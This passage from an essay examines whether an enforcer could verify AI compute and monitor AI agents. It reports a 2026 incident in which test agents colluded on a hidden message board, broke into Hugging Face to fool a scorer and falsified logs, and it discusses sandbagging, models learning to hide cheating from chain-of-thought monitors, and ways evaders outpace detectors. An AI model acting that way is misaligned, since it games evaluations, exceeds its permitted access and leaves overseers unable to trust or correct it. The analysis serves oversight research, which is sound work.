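The enforcer's tools would also improve. If efficiency tripled every year, the enforcer could do three times as much each year with the same chips, for instance by having AI compare every satellite image, electricity bill and customs record. It would also have far more chips than anyone in hiding. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which those with the most computing power keep the most capable AI as long as everyone benefits from the same improvements. A secret project with 410 chips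 might match today's best AI in five years, but by then the enforcer would have much better AI.

This reply is strong if the danger comes from a rival. To overthrow the enforcer, a rival needs AI that can compete with the enforcer's, and the capability this requires rises as the most advanced AI improves. Many cyberattacks may also require increasingly capable AI. An AI that could break into most computers today might achieve little against software that a later AI had repaired.

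The reply is much weaker for a weapon whose effect does not depend on how advanced the enforcer is. If AI at a certain level can help someone design a pathogen that kills billions, it stays dangerous when better AI exists, unless the enforcer has used the better AI to develop vaccines or other defences. Meanwhile, the amount of hardware needed to reach that level keeps shrinking. So an enforcer could let small projects go only if it cared about nothing but staying in power.

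More capable AI would also help whoever was hiding. Scher and Thiergart warn that it might find new ways to make advanced chips without the factories that inspectors watch. Tamper-proof hardware is a particular worry because inspectors cannot update it as quickly as attackers improve. Scher and Thiergart think that trying now to design a system that would withstand superintelligent AI is probably futile.

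The enforcer could try to keep dangerous work from needing less hardware by banning research into more efficient training. A civilization willing to stagnate might accept such a ban, and undeclared chips would gradually wear out while it lasted. But this research consists largely of ideas and ordinary programming, so the enforcer would have to police what people and AI systems thought about as well as what they built. Without a ban, or if it failed, dangerous work might eventually fit on a home computer. Locating such computers would then be of little use to inspectors, because almost every house would have one.

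## Knowing what a computer is being used for

An inspector who has found every large data centre still does not know what the chips inside are doing. The same chips can train a dangerous AI model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Owners could declare which models, data and programs they used, and inspectors could check the declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how to do this for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months.

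### Checking a declaration

Suppose a company declares that it used 10,000 chips for 90 days to train a model for doctors. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared training produced this model. They also have to test the model, for instance to see whether it would help someone make a pathogen. And they have to account for all the chips, because if the training needed only 8,000, the other 2,000 could have been used for something else.

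A careful cheat will target the weakest of these checks. If inspectors catch 99 per cent of false reports but only 60 per cent of hidden work, he will hide his work, and they will have about a 60 per cent chance of catching him. Better tests of the declared model would not help, because he is doing the forbidden work elsewhere.

Baker and colleagues leave open which tests would show that a model is safe. Inspectors can confirm that a model scored below some limit on a test of biological knowledge, but somebody still has to show that models below the limit are harmless.

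These methods are for rival governments that want to check on each other without revealing secrets. A dominant enforcer would have an easier task in some ways, because it could run the chip factories itself and send inspectors to read whatever they liked. But those inspectors could then steal or sell any company's secrets.

### Signed reports from the chip

A chip can help report on its own work, a process engineers call attestation. The chip contains a secret key that it uses to sign messages, and others can check the signatures but not forge them. When the chip starts up, a feature called secure boot lets it load only approved system software. That software records which program, model and data the chip used, and the chip signs the record. The chip can also keep a count of its records, so the owner cannot delete one unnoticed.

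Limited versions of this already exist. The UK's AI Security Institute has used a related feature, confidential computing, in a pilot to test AI models without exposing the developer's or the tester's secrets. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features in the chips of 2025, or in the next generation, would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

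*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before regulators can rely on it. Citing earlier work, it reports that confidential computing on these chips did not yet support jobs that use several chips at once. The largest training runs use thousands of chips.

### Re-running some of the work

Inspectors can check a declaration without trusting the owner's chips by repeating part of the work on chips of their own. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. An inspector picks two consecutive checkpoints at random, starts from the earlier one and repeats the training on the declared data. If the declaration is true, she should get the later one. For a model already in use, she can ask it some of the recorded questions again and compare the answers.

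Even when owners report honestly, results may differ slightly because computers round numbers. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so the same job can give different results. The draft design *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would have owners record everything that affects the rounding, such as the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together. Inspectors could then reproduce the result exactly.

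A matching result is not conclusive, because a dishonest developer might construct false records that pass the test. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring the developer to train on the data in a random order, and by checking that each checkpoint has memorized the most recent data best. Baker and colleagues write that researchers had tested such defences only in limited experiments, and that someone might find a new way around them.

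### Watching the wires and the power supply

Inspectors could also record what goes in and out of a data centre. In the draft design, devices on the network cables convert the traffic into hashes, short codes that change if the traffic changes but can't be used to reconstruct it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. Later they choose some at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data in a sealed room, where each side's computers re-run the work and compare the results.

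Stock exchanges already record their network traffic with similar equipment. But *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) points out that devices on the outside connections make it harder to get the results of hidden work out, and do not directly prevent the work itself. An owner might still leak results by other routes, such as radio signals or power lines, and the draft design aims to keep such leaks very slow rather than stop them completely. At one kilobit per second, an owner could leak about 11 megabytes a day. A 16-gigabyte AI model would take four years to leak at that rate, but the text of a weapon design could leak within hours.

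To see the hidden work itself, inspectors would have to monitor traffic between the chips. A single connection can carry a terabyte per second, so they could record only samples. They would also need manufacturers to redesign some of the connecting hardware. Baker and colleagues say that even with the recordings, working out whether the chips ran only the declared program is an unsolved problem.

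Power meters are a simpler way to detect AI training. Training repeats the same cycle of calculations, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a detector for this rhythm on simulated power data. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. When the operator used the most effective of eight hiding methods, the detector missed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day it still caught at least 87 per cent of these runs.

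In small-scale experiments, hiding also increased the computing needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267 per cent. At those rates, a project that needed 1,000 chips would need about 1,900 to 3,700 to hide.

A detector trained to recognise forbidden work may miss kinds that were not in its training data. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) considers an alternative in which inspectors record the electrical signature of each permitted job and look for anything that doesn't match, so they would not need to know in advance what a cheat might run.

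Accounting for every chip is harder than recognising large training runs. A busy AI chip may do anything from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of the calculations it is capable of, depending on the job and how well the program is written. An owner could therefore exaggerate how much computing a declared job needs and use the excess for something else. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the computing in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could be doing hidden work. In five years, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today may need only 410. To rule out a hidden project of that size, inspectors would have to account for 99.6 per cent of the data centre's computing.

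### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything more. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, are different colours. She holds them behind her back, decides whether to swap them and shows them to you again. You tell her whether she swapped them, and you both repeat this 20 times. If the balls were identical, your chance of guessing correctly every time would be about one in a million. If you are right every time, she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still does not know which one is red.

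A company could use the same principle to prove that an approved AI model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model's internal numbers. Such proofs exist for language models but are slow. The draft design cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion internal numbers had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. At that rate, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day.

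In the design's example, a company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day. Proving every answer at that rate would take about 158 million chips, nearly 800 times as many as the company owns. So inspectors would have to ask for proofs of only a small random sample of the answers.

### What a sample can miss

If a share p of the requests is forbidden, the chance that n random checks catch at least one is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. This chance does not depend on the total number of requests, so a large data centre needs no more checks than a small one. The company could prove 11,000 answers a day with about 100 chips, or 0.05 per cent of its total. The table shows what those checks would catch, assuming that each check always detects a forbidden request.

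| Forbidden requests in a day, out of 17 billion | Chance that 11,000 checks catch at least one |
|---|---|
| 17 million | practically 100% |
| 4.7 million | 95% |
| 1.7 million | 67% |
| 17,000 | 1% |
| 1 | one in 1.5 million |

A day without a failed check is good evidence that fewer than about 4.7 million requests were forbidden. Because the evidence accumulates, someone who made 17,000 forbidden requests every day would have a 98 per cent chance of being exposed within a year. That risk would deter a government with a lot to lose, but someone who needs only one dangerous answer can expect to get it.

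To have a 99 per cent chance of catching a single forbidden request, inspectors would have to check 99 per cent of all requests. Re-running that many would roughly double the computing required, which a rich enforcer might accept. But re-running shows only that the declared model gave the declared answer. Inspectors can tell exactly whether a model is on an approved list, but deciding whether someone used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgement. If an AI reviewer misjudged one forbidden conversation in 100, it would miss 1 per cent of them even if it checked every conversation.

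In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think nobody could reliably verify compliance with rules about data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Their standard is the confidence governments need to sign an agreement. An enforcer that had to catch every violation would need far more confidence than that.

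### Computing on data the machine cannot read

An AI reviewer can only judge a conversation it can read. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data and return an encrypted answer that only the customer can decrypt.

Suppose a customer wants a server to add 20 and 30 without learning either number. She adds a secret 7 to the first and a secret 9 to the second, and sends 27 and 39. The server returns 66. She subtracts 16 and gets 50. Fully homomorphic encryption is far more elaborate, and lets the server multiply as well as add. With those two operations, the server can closely approximate the calculations in a language model. But each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further multiplications, so the server regularly has to restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping.

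*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, a small language model, took 94.5 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens on one H100 chip and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, one H100 should need about 5 milliseconds, roughly the time it takes to read the model from the chip's memory. Encryption therefore makes the work very roughly 20,000 times slower on one chip. These times do not include writing a full reply.

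The technology is improving quickly. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes a system 4.5 times as fast as an earlier method that took almost 28 minutes. But if the slowdown halved every year, it would still take about 14 years to disappear.

At present this makes homomorphic encryption useless for hiding a large project. If encryption slowed training as much as it slows answering questions, a secret project that would otherwise need 410 chips would need about eight million. But a plotter with one question can wait a few minutes or hours for the answer. An inspector could re-run the encrypted calculation and confirm that the server had used an approved model, but she would not learn whether the customer had asked about anthrax.

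### What Rice's theorem rules out

No general method can tell inspectors everything a program might do before anyone runs it. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of this in 1953. He showed that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property, provided that the property depends on what a program computes rather than how it is written, and that some programs have it and others lack it.

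No detector can correctly determine, for every program, whether it would print the design of a certain weapon. If an inspector had such a detector, she could take any program and write a second one that runs the first silently, then prints the design if the first finishes. The detector would flag the second program if the first would finish, and not otherwise. She could then determine whether any program would finish, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always do.

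This limits the enforcer less than it might seem to. An inspector who re-runs a past computation can see what the program did in that case, without having to predict what it would do in every other. The enforcer can also stop any program that exceeds a time limit. And it could avoid having to judge every program correctly by permitting only those that somebody had proved safe, though it would then refuse many harmless ones.

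Engineers have proved that some software, including an operating system called seL4, does what its specification requires. Such proofs take a lot of work, and complicated programs are hard to prove correct, though Baker and colleagues think AI could make the proofs easier to produce.

For language models, the number of possible prompts is a bigger obstacle than Rice's theorem. A model takes a limited number of steps to produce each token, so it always finishes that token. But Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10<sup>650</sup> possible prompts of 128 tokens, which is too many to test. A mathematical proof could cover them all at once, but only if somebody could define a dangerous answer exactly.

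### Permits, keys and compulsory proofs

The enforcer could avoid some of these problems by permitting only approved programs and enforcing the rule with chips designed to run nothing else. Baker and colleagues describe AI chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a licence. iPhones have a similar lock that restricts what software they can run. People often broke it in the early to mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

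Permits would slow innovation, because programmers constantly change their programs and run them to see what happens. If 30 million programmers each tried ten new versions a day, the enforcer would have to judge 300 million programs a day. AI could do this quickly, but would probably reject some valuable inventions because they looked unfamiliar. Whoever issued the permits could also shut down a competitor's or a critic's computers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone uses this power.

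A list of approved programs also gives the enforcer limited control, because spreadsheets, web browsers and language models follow instructions that their users supply. Someone can use the same approved language model to plan a birthday party or an attack. The enforcer would have to control those instructions too, or ban the programs that accept them, which include many of the most useful ones.

The enforcer could instead demand everyone's decryption keys, so that inspectors could read encrypted traffic and encrypted questions to AI models. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the questions would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing them. The greater harm would be to privacy and commerce, because the same encryption protects medical records, bank payments and trade secrets, and a thief who copied the enforcer's keys could read them all. A plotter could also refuse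 to hand over his key. Inspectors might notice an encrypted message with no registered key, but they could easily overlook one hidden inside an ordinary photograph.

Governments have often resisted inspections for fear of what else the inspectors might learn. Harack and colleagues give the example of Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors because he worried that foreign powers could use information about his security forces to attack his regime. A company might likewise keep a valuable secret off its computers, even if that slowed its work.

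Compulsory zero-knowledge proofs would protect privacy much better. In principle, a customer could prove that an approved AI reviewer had found her question harmless, without showing the question to anyone. The main burden would be computing, and at present the proofs would require an enormous amount of it. A proof would also show only that the reviewer had passed the question, and the reviewer could be wrong.

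New mathematics, including mathematics discovered by AI, could make this surveillance easier or harder. Faster homomorphic encryption would help people hide what they were doing, and faster zero-knowledge proofs would help them show that it was permitted. A way to break today's encryption would let the enforcer read more, but it might also let owners forge the signatures on their chips' reports. The two encrypted versions of Llama from late 2026 got their speed largely from better ways of arranging the data and dividing the work among chips, but encrypted computing is still far too slow to hide a large training run.

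### Phones and home computers

Most of these methods are for data centres, where inspectors can guard the doors and install meters. Baker and colleagues leave out smaller computers, partly because checking them would intrude much more on ordinary life. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules for sensitive mobile devices, such as weapons, would be extremely hard to verify. They also note that the best consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. The enforcer might have to inspect these consumer chips too, or make manufacturers limit their capabilities.

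One way to cover small devices would be to keep the most capable models encrypted, so that only locked chips could run them. This might work for new models, but it would not recover a model that people had already copied. The locks would also have to be extremely reliable. If they held on 99.99 per cent of ten billion phones and computers, a million would still be open. And if someone found a flaw in one type of phone, publishing it could open every phone of that type.

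Baker and colleagues doubt that anyone could prevent a given kind of forbidden computing indefinitely, because chips and programs keep improving. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced AI while people prepare defences against what it can do. An enforcer that wanted to last for millions of years could rely on these checks permanently only if it also stopped that progress.

A surveillance system could watch the user instead of the device, but the cameras in Bostrom's Panopticon would not show what an AI agent did on a phone while the screen was dark.

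## Watching AI agents

An AI agent pursues a task by itself over many steps, such as writing programs, searching the internet or handing work to other agents. Cameras can't record most of this, so an enforcer has to monitor the computers that run the agent. That makes agents easier to watch than people in some ways and much harder in others.

### What an enforcer can record and test

The operator of an AI agent can record every command the agent gives and every message it sends. Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, called the chain of thought, and the operator can save that too. These records reveal more about an agent than Bostrom's cameras would reveal about a person.

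An enforcer can also test copies of an AI agent. A human official being tested with bribes would grow suspicious after one or two, but the enforcer could offer the same bribe to 3,000 fresh copies of an AI official, none of which would know about the other offers. If every copy refused, the enforcer could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 would accept in that situation. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends tests of this kind, including simulated emergencies designed to provoke bad behaviour.

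False alarms also do less harm to AI agents than to people. An enforcer has to question or detain an innocent person it suspects, but it can pause an innocent agent, examine it and let it continue from where it stopped.

Tests are less informative if the agent behaves well only because it recognises them. The 3,000 refusals would then show only that the agent refuses bribes when it thinks somebody is testing it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers posed by the company's Claude models, lists as a limitation that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

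The volume of the records is another problem. An agent that works for several days can produce millions of tokens. Five million tokens are roughly 3.75 million words, which would take a person 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. An enforcer watching thousands of agents would have to leave nearly all the reading to other AI.

A plot can also spread faster among agents than among people. A human plotter has to recruit people one at a time, and any of them may report him. An agent may work alongside thousands of copies of itself, and whatever led it to defect may lead them to do the same. The copies can communicate in a shorthand that outsiders struggle to follow.

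### Watchers that outnumber the watched

Finnveden and colleagues propose handling the volume of surveillance with more AI, because they expect a dominant institution's loyal AI systems to outnumber all other AI and all humans. Assigning one of these systems to watch each person would take only a small part of the AI workforce, but watching the workforce just as closely would take half of it, and that half would still be unwatched.

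The institution could save resources by watching most agents less closely. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervisors to guard against changes in an agent's goals. They accept that the supervisors might not be able to judge every action the agent takes, but think the supervisors could block catastrophic ones.

Supervision works only if the supervisors can recognise a catastrophic action. A thousand beginners watching a chess grandmaster would see every move without knowing which one had won the game, though they would notice an illegal move. Weaker supervisors can likewise enforce simple rules, such as a ban on accessing a certain computer, but they may overlook a plan in which every step looks permitted. The enforcer might therefore have to ban any AI more capable than its own, as Finnveden and colleagues concede.

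### What a ban on better AI would require

Inspectors can recognise a bomb when they find one, but to enforce this ban they would have to measure how capable an AI system is. A developer could train its system to do badly on their tests. A system might also deliberately underperform without being trained to, which researchers call sandbagging.

The inspectors would have to detect a better AI during training, before anyone used it. Once it was running, all the watchers might fail to understand it for the same reason, and adding more of them would not help. But training needs fewer chips every year, unless the enforcer also stops research into efficiency.

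The enforcer could instead try to stay ahead by improving its own AI, and its huge advantage in computing power would help. But each new generation would be more capable than the AI checking it, so the enforcer would have the same problem in its own laboratories. Smaller steps would make each check easier but require more checks. If each step had a 99.9 per cent chance of preserving the AI's loyalty, the chance of it staying loyal through 1,000 steps would be only 37 per cent.

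### The break-in of July 2026

In early 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

A few months later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to isolate them from the internet and one another. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat.

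METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Most hoped to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One agent called it malicious and stayed out, but more than 90 per cent of those already active on the board joined in.

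According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to controlling parts of several groups of machines. OpenAI did not know the attack was happening, though its staff had seen several signs of trouble in the preceding weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use message boards in June |
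| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After agents had overloaded an internal service, staff found that they had also taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shut the intruders out | It announced the break-in on 16 July |
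| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff began stopping the tests within six hours and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 19 July came eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face, and it was about a separate attack on OpenAI's own computers. By then the break-in at Hugging Face was over. Many of the agents had stopped running on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine, and Hugging Face had locked out the rest.

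Like the CIA's information about Khalid al-Mihdhar, the earlier warnings did not reach everyone who needed them. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. A team had seen agents using one in May, and the staff who investigated the alert on 27 June had found one too.

### What investigators could reconstruct

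OpenAI learned much of the history only by going back through its records. The agents had left their first message for one another on 12 May, more than two months before the alert that exposed the attack. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning in millions of past runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that contributed to the main model involved, and that this training had sometimes rewarded cheating.

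For METR's investigation, three people spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts. If each took 250 hours to read, one person reading full-time would need about 160 years to finish them. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of AI to analyse the material, or about $300 per transcript.

METR estimates that its records cover a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the message board in the week it studied. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. An enforcer would have to keep its logs where no agent could alter them, but the agents in this incident had taken control of systems that OpenAI thought they could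 not reach.

Even complete records can be hard to understand. Agents wrote to one another in long strings of abbreviations, and often seemed to understand a message immediately even when the investigators thought it lacked the necessary context. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of some large project, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

The AI reviewers made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reviewing. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, the reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, partly because the other agents had approved the change.

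These reviewers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. METR saw no sign that the reviewers lied, but was not confident it would have noticed. An enforcer that used the same model for its watchers and its workers would face this problem everywhere.

None of the agents told a human what was going on, and a search of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it. An enforcer could probably get more agents to report by giving them a way to do so and training them to use it. Until then, it could not expect a large conspiracy of agents to produce an informer, as a large conspiracy of people might.

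The message board also shows how a ban on better AI could miss what agents can do as a group. METR thinks the agents achieved things together that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. An enforcer that tested each system separately might approve them all, even if its watchers could not follow what the systems did together.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a similar search through old records. Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. Anthropic found these cases by having AI search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed some transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January and had gone unnoticed in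 its records for seven months. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

### How far the incident applies to an enforcer

OpenAI had designed these tests to see what the models could do with some safeguards switched off, not to catch defecting agents. It had also concentrated its monitoring of agents' reasoning on its own programmers' use of AI. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a system with every safeguard running would miss a plot.

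OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers' agents cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100.

These results are encouraging, but OpenAI obtained them after it knew what to look for. METR's investigation does not confirm them, because its agreement with the company excluded the question of how well the safeguards worked. A hundredfold reduction may also be too small when there are many agents, because once one agent starts a message board, others can join it. If one agent in 1,000 would start a board, about 30 would do so in an experiment with 30,000 agents. After a hundredfold reduction, the chance that at least one did would still be 26 per cent, or 95 per cent with 300,000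 agents.

The agents were also easier to detect than agents determined to rebel would be. They were cheating on a test rather than trying to overthrow anyone, and they planned openly in their chains of thought. They often tried to get past automatic security checks, but METR found very little reasoning about how to deceive people.

The human errors are more likely to recur in an enforcer's system, because the people involved had real warnings and let the work continue. OpenAI has since changed its rule so that staff are supposed to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. That would have been fast enough in July, when more than two days passed between the first message on the main board and the break-in. But the rule also means more interruptions. With a million agent runs a day and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, staff would have to investigate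 or pause 1,000 innocent runs a day.

An enforcer would have to test its own AI with some restrictions removed, as OpenAI did, to learn what the AI could do. Those tests would need some of the closest watching.

### What METR concluded about Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic argues in its risk report that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

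Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

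An enforcer could not count on limited ability to keep it safe, because its AI soldiers and police would be capable of removing it if they turned against it. It would have to rely on training and monitoring to keep them loyal, and METR had less confidence in those measures than in the limits on ability.

### Reading a model's goals from the inside

If watchers could see an AI agent's goals, they would not have to wait for it to act. An operator can read every number inside an AI model, but there are billions of them and nobody knows what most of them mean. Interpretability is the attempt to work out their meaning. One common tool is a probe, a small program trained to detect the internal activity that accompanies behaviour such as lying.

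Researchers have had some success finding hidden goals in models they had altered themselves. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in the software that graded its answers, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams, which could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, found the goal. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. Access to more than a model's behaviour can therefore help a great deal, though in this case the training data contained clues. The teams also knew there was something to find, which an enforcer checking a model that seemed loyal would not know.

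Interpreting a model's ordinary thinking is slower. Other Anthropic researchers traced the steps a Claude model took to reach particular answers, and reported in 2025 that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of what the model was doing.

The tools have probably improved since, but they still do not establish whether a model is loyal. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that there were no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results on this, but she notes that training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. In the Hugging Face case, METR relied on the agents' messages, actions and written reasoning. It could not question the main model because OpenAI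 had cut off access to it after the incident.

An agent's written reasoning is the easiest part of its thinking to read, but an enforcer could make it unreliable by penalising what the agent writes there. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it intended to cheat, it learned to leave this out and often went on cheating. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought.

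Probes could fail in the same way. Suppose an enforcer's training method always produced disloyal models, and a probe detected 99 per cent of them. If the enforcer discarded every flagged model and trained another, a model would pass after about 100 attempts on average, and it would be disloyal too.

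## Keeping up with evaders who adapt

Surveillance can select for people it fails to catch, just as a probe can select for disloyal AI models it fails to flag. Defectors the enforcer catches stop, but the rest carry on and newcomers copy them. The earlier calculation left this out because it assumed that attempts were independent.

Suppose 10,000 people a year try to smuggle something, and one in 1,000 of them has found an unusual method. The enforcer catches 99 per cent of those who use ordinary methods, but only 10 per cent of those who use the unusual one. Each year, every smuggler copies the method of a randomly chosen smuggler who succeeded the year before.

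| Year | Smugglers using the unusual method | Smugglers the enforcer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 8% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 80% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 90% |

The detectors are as good in the fourth year as in the first. They fail because the people they could catch have gone.

Evaders can adapt this way only if they learn which methods worked and pass them on. Nobody will copy a plotter who has already destroyed civilization, and nobody can learn from a lone plotter who keeps the method secret. But plotters can borrow methods that other people developed for less harmful purposes. If an enforcer also used its cameras against petty theft and tax fraud, millions of people would have a reason to find out what the cameras miss.

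### Miller's dilemma

The enforcer can improve its detectors too, but in 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that this would not make a totalitarian state permanent. He reasoned that when interests conflict for long enough, as between predators and prey or parasites and hosts, each side evolves ways to counter the other. An AI that oppressed people according to fixed values and priorities would be static and brittle, and its subjects would eventually stumble on ways to weaken its control. If the AI could change its values and priorities, it might adapt faster than its subjects, but the regime would then no longer be the one its founders meant to preserve.

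Miller thought human rulers would do no better. A dictator might want his family to rule forever, but bad marriages and the randomness of inheritance usually ruin such plans within a few generations. He added that his intuition about the AI could easily be wrong.

### New methods, same goals

When evaders adapt, an enforcer can change its methods without changing its goals. An antivirus company, for example, updates its software every day to recognise new viruses, but its purpose stays the same.

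*AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution might teach its AI systems new skills even if their values turn out to be as entangled with their knowledge as a person's seem to be. The institution would experiment to find the smallest change to a trusted AI that provides the skill, then test the altered AI thoroughly before relying on it.

Sometimes the goal would need interpreting. For example, the founders might have banned weapons of mass destruction, and somebody might then invent a device they never imagined. The institution could run several copies of an AI that knew what the founders wanted, give each copy the evidence in a different order and compare the verdicts. It would suspect drift if the verdict depended on the order, or if the original AI heard a fair summary and still rejected what a better-informed version had concluded. It could then settle for a safe but imperfect decision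 and keep its systems away from whatever had caused the problem. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to avoid.

If they are right, an enforcer can adapt and remain the same enforcer, but testing each update takes time. If approval takes 30 days and evaders find a new method every 20 days, they will always have at least one method that the enforcer's watchers cannot recognise. If approval takes one day, they will have one only about 5 per cent of the time. The enforcer therefore has to balance keeping its goals safe against responding quickly.

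The most cautious institution that Finnveden and colleagues consider would halt technological progress altogether so that its AI never had to judge anything new. It would then be the standing target that Miller describes, unless it could also stop everyone else from inventing.

### Whether people could evolve an answer

Another reply to Miller is that technology changes too fast for the watched population to evolve a response. A gene that gave its carriers 1 per cent more surviving children would take about 1,400 generations, or nearly 40,000 years, to spread from one person in a million to half the population. An enforcer that kept inventing would have replaced its technology many times by then.

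Evolution can be much faster when the pressure is extreme and the useful trait is already common. During Mozambique's civil war, poachers killed most of the elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory, and the share of females born without tusks rose from about 19 to 51 per cent. But an enforcer that removed only a few thousand plotters a year from a population of billions would exert hardly any pressure.

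The reply also depends on the enforcer continuing to invent. If the enforcer chose to stop, that gene would have time to spread 25 times over in a million years. A defender of permanent control can rely on rapid progress or on stagnation, but not both.

Miller has to assume that resisting the regime leads to more children, but secretly building a weapon doesn't obviously do so. Sheep have become tamer over about 10,000 years because farmers chose which ones bred. An enforcer that controlled human reproduction could select for obedience in the same way. If medicine abolished ageing and people rarely had children, there would be little selection of any kind.

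Techniques spread much faster than genes, and AI agents can copy them almost instantly. Miller's dilemma is therefore more serious as an argument about invention than about heredity.

### How the body polices its cells

Animal bodies have policed their own cells for hundreds of millions of years. The cells have to cooperate, and cancer begins when one of them starts to multiply at the expense of the rest. Those who think permanent control is possible cite this long record and point out that the policing doesn't seem to have become harder. Their opponents reply that evolution has still not produced an immune system that reliably stops cancer.

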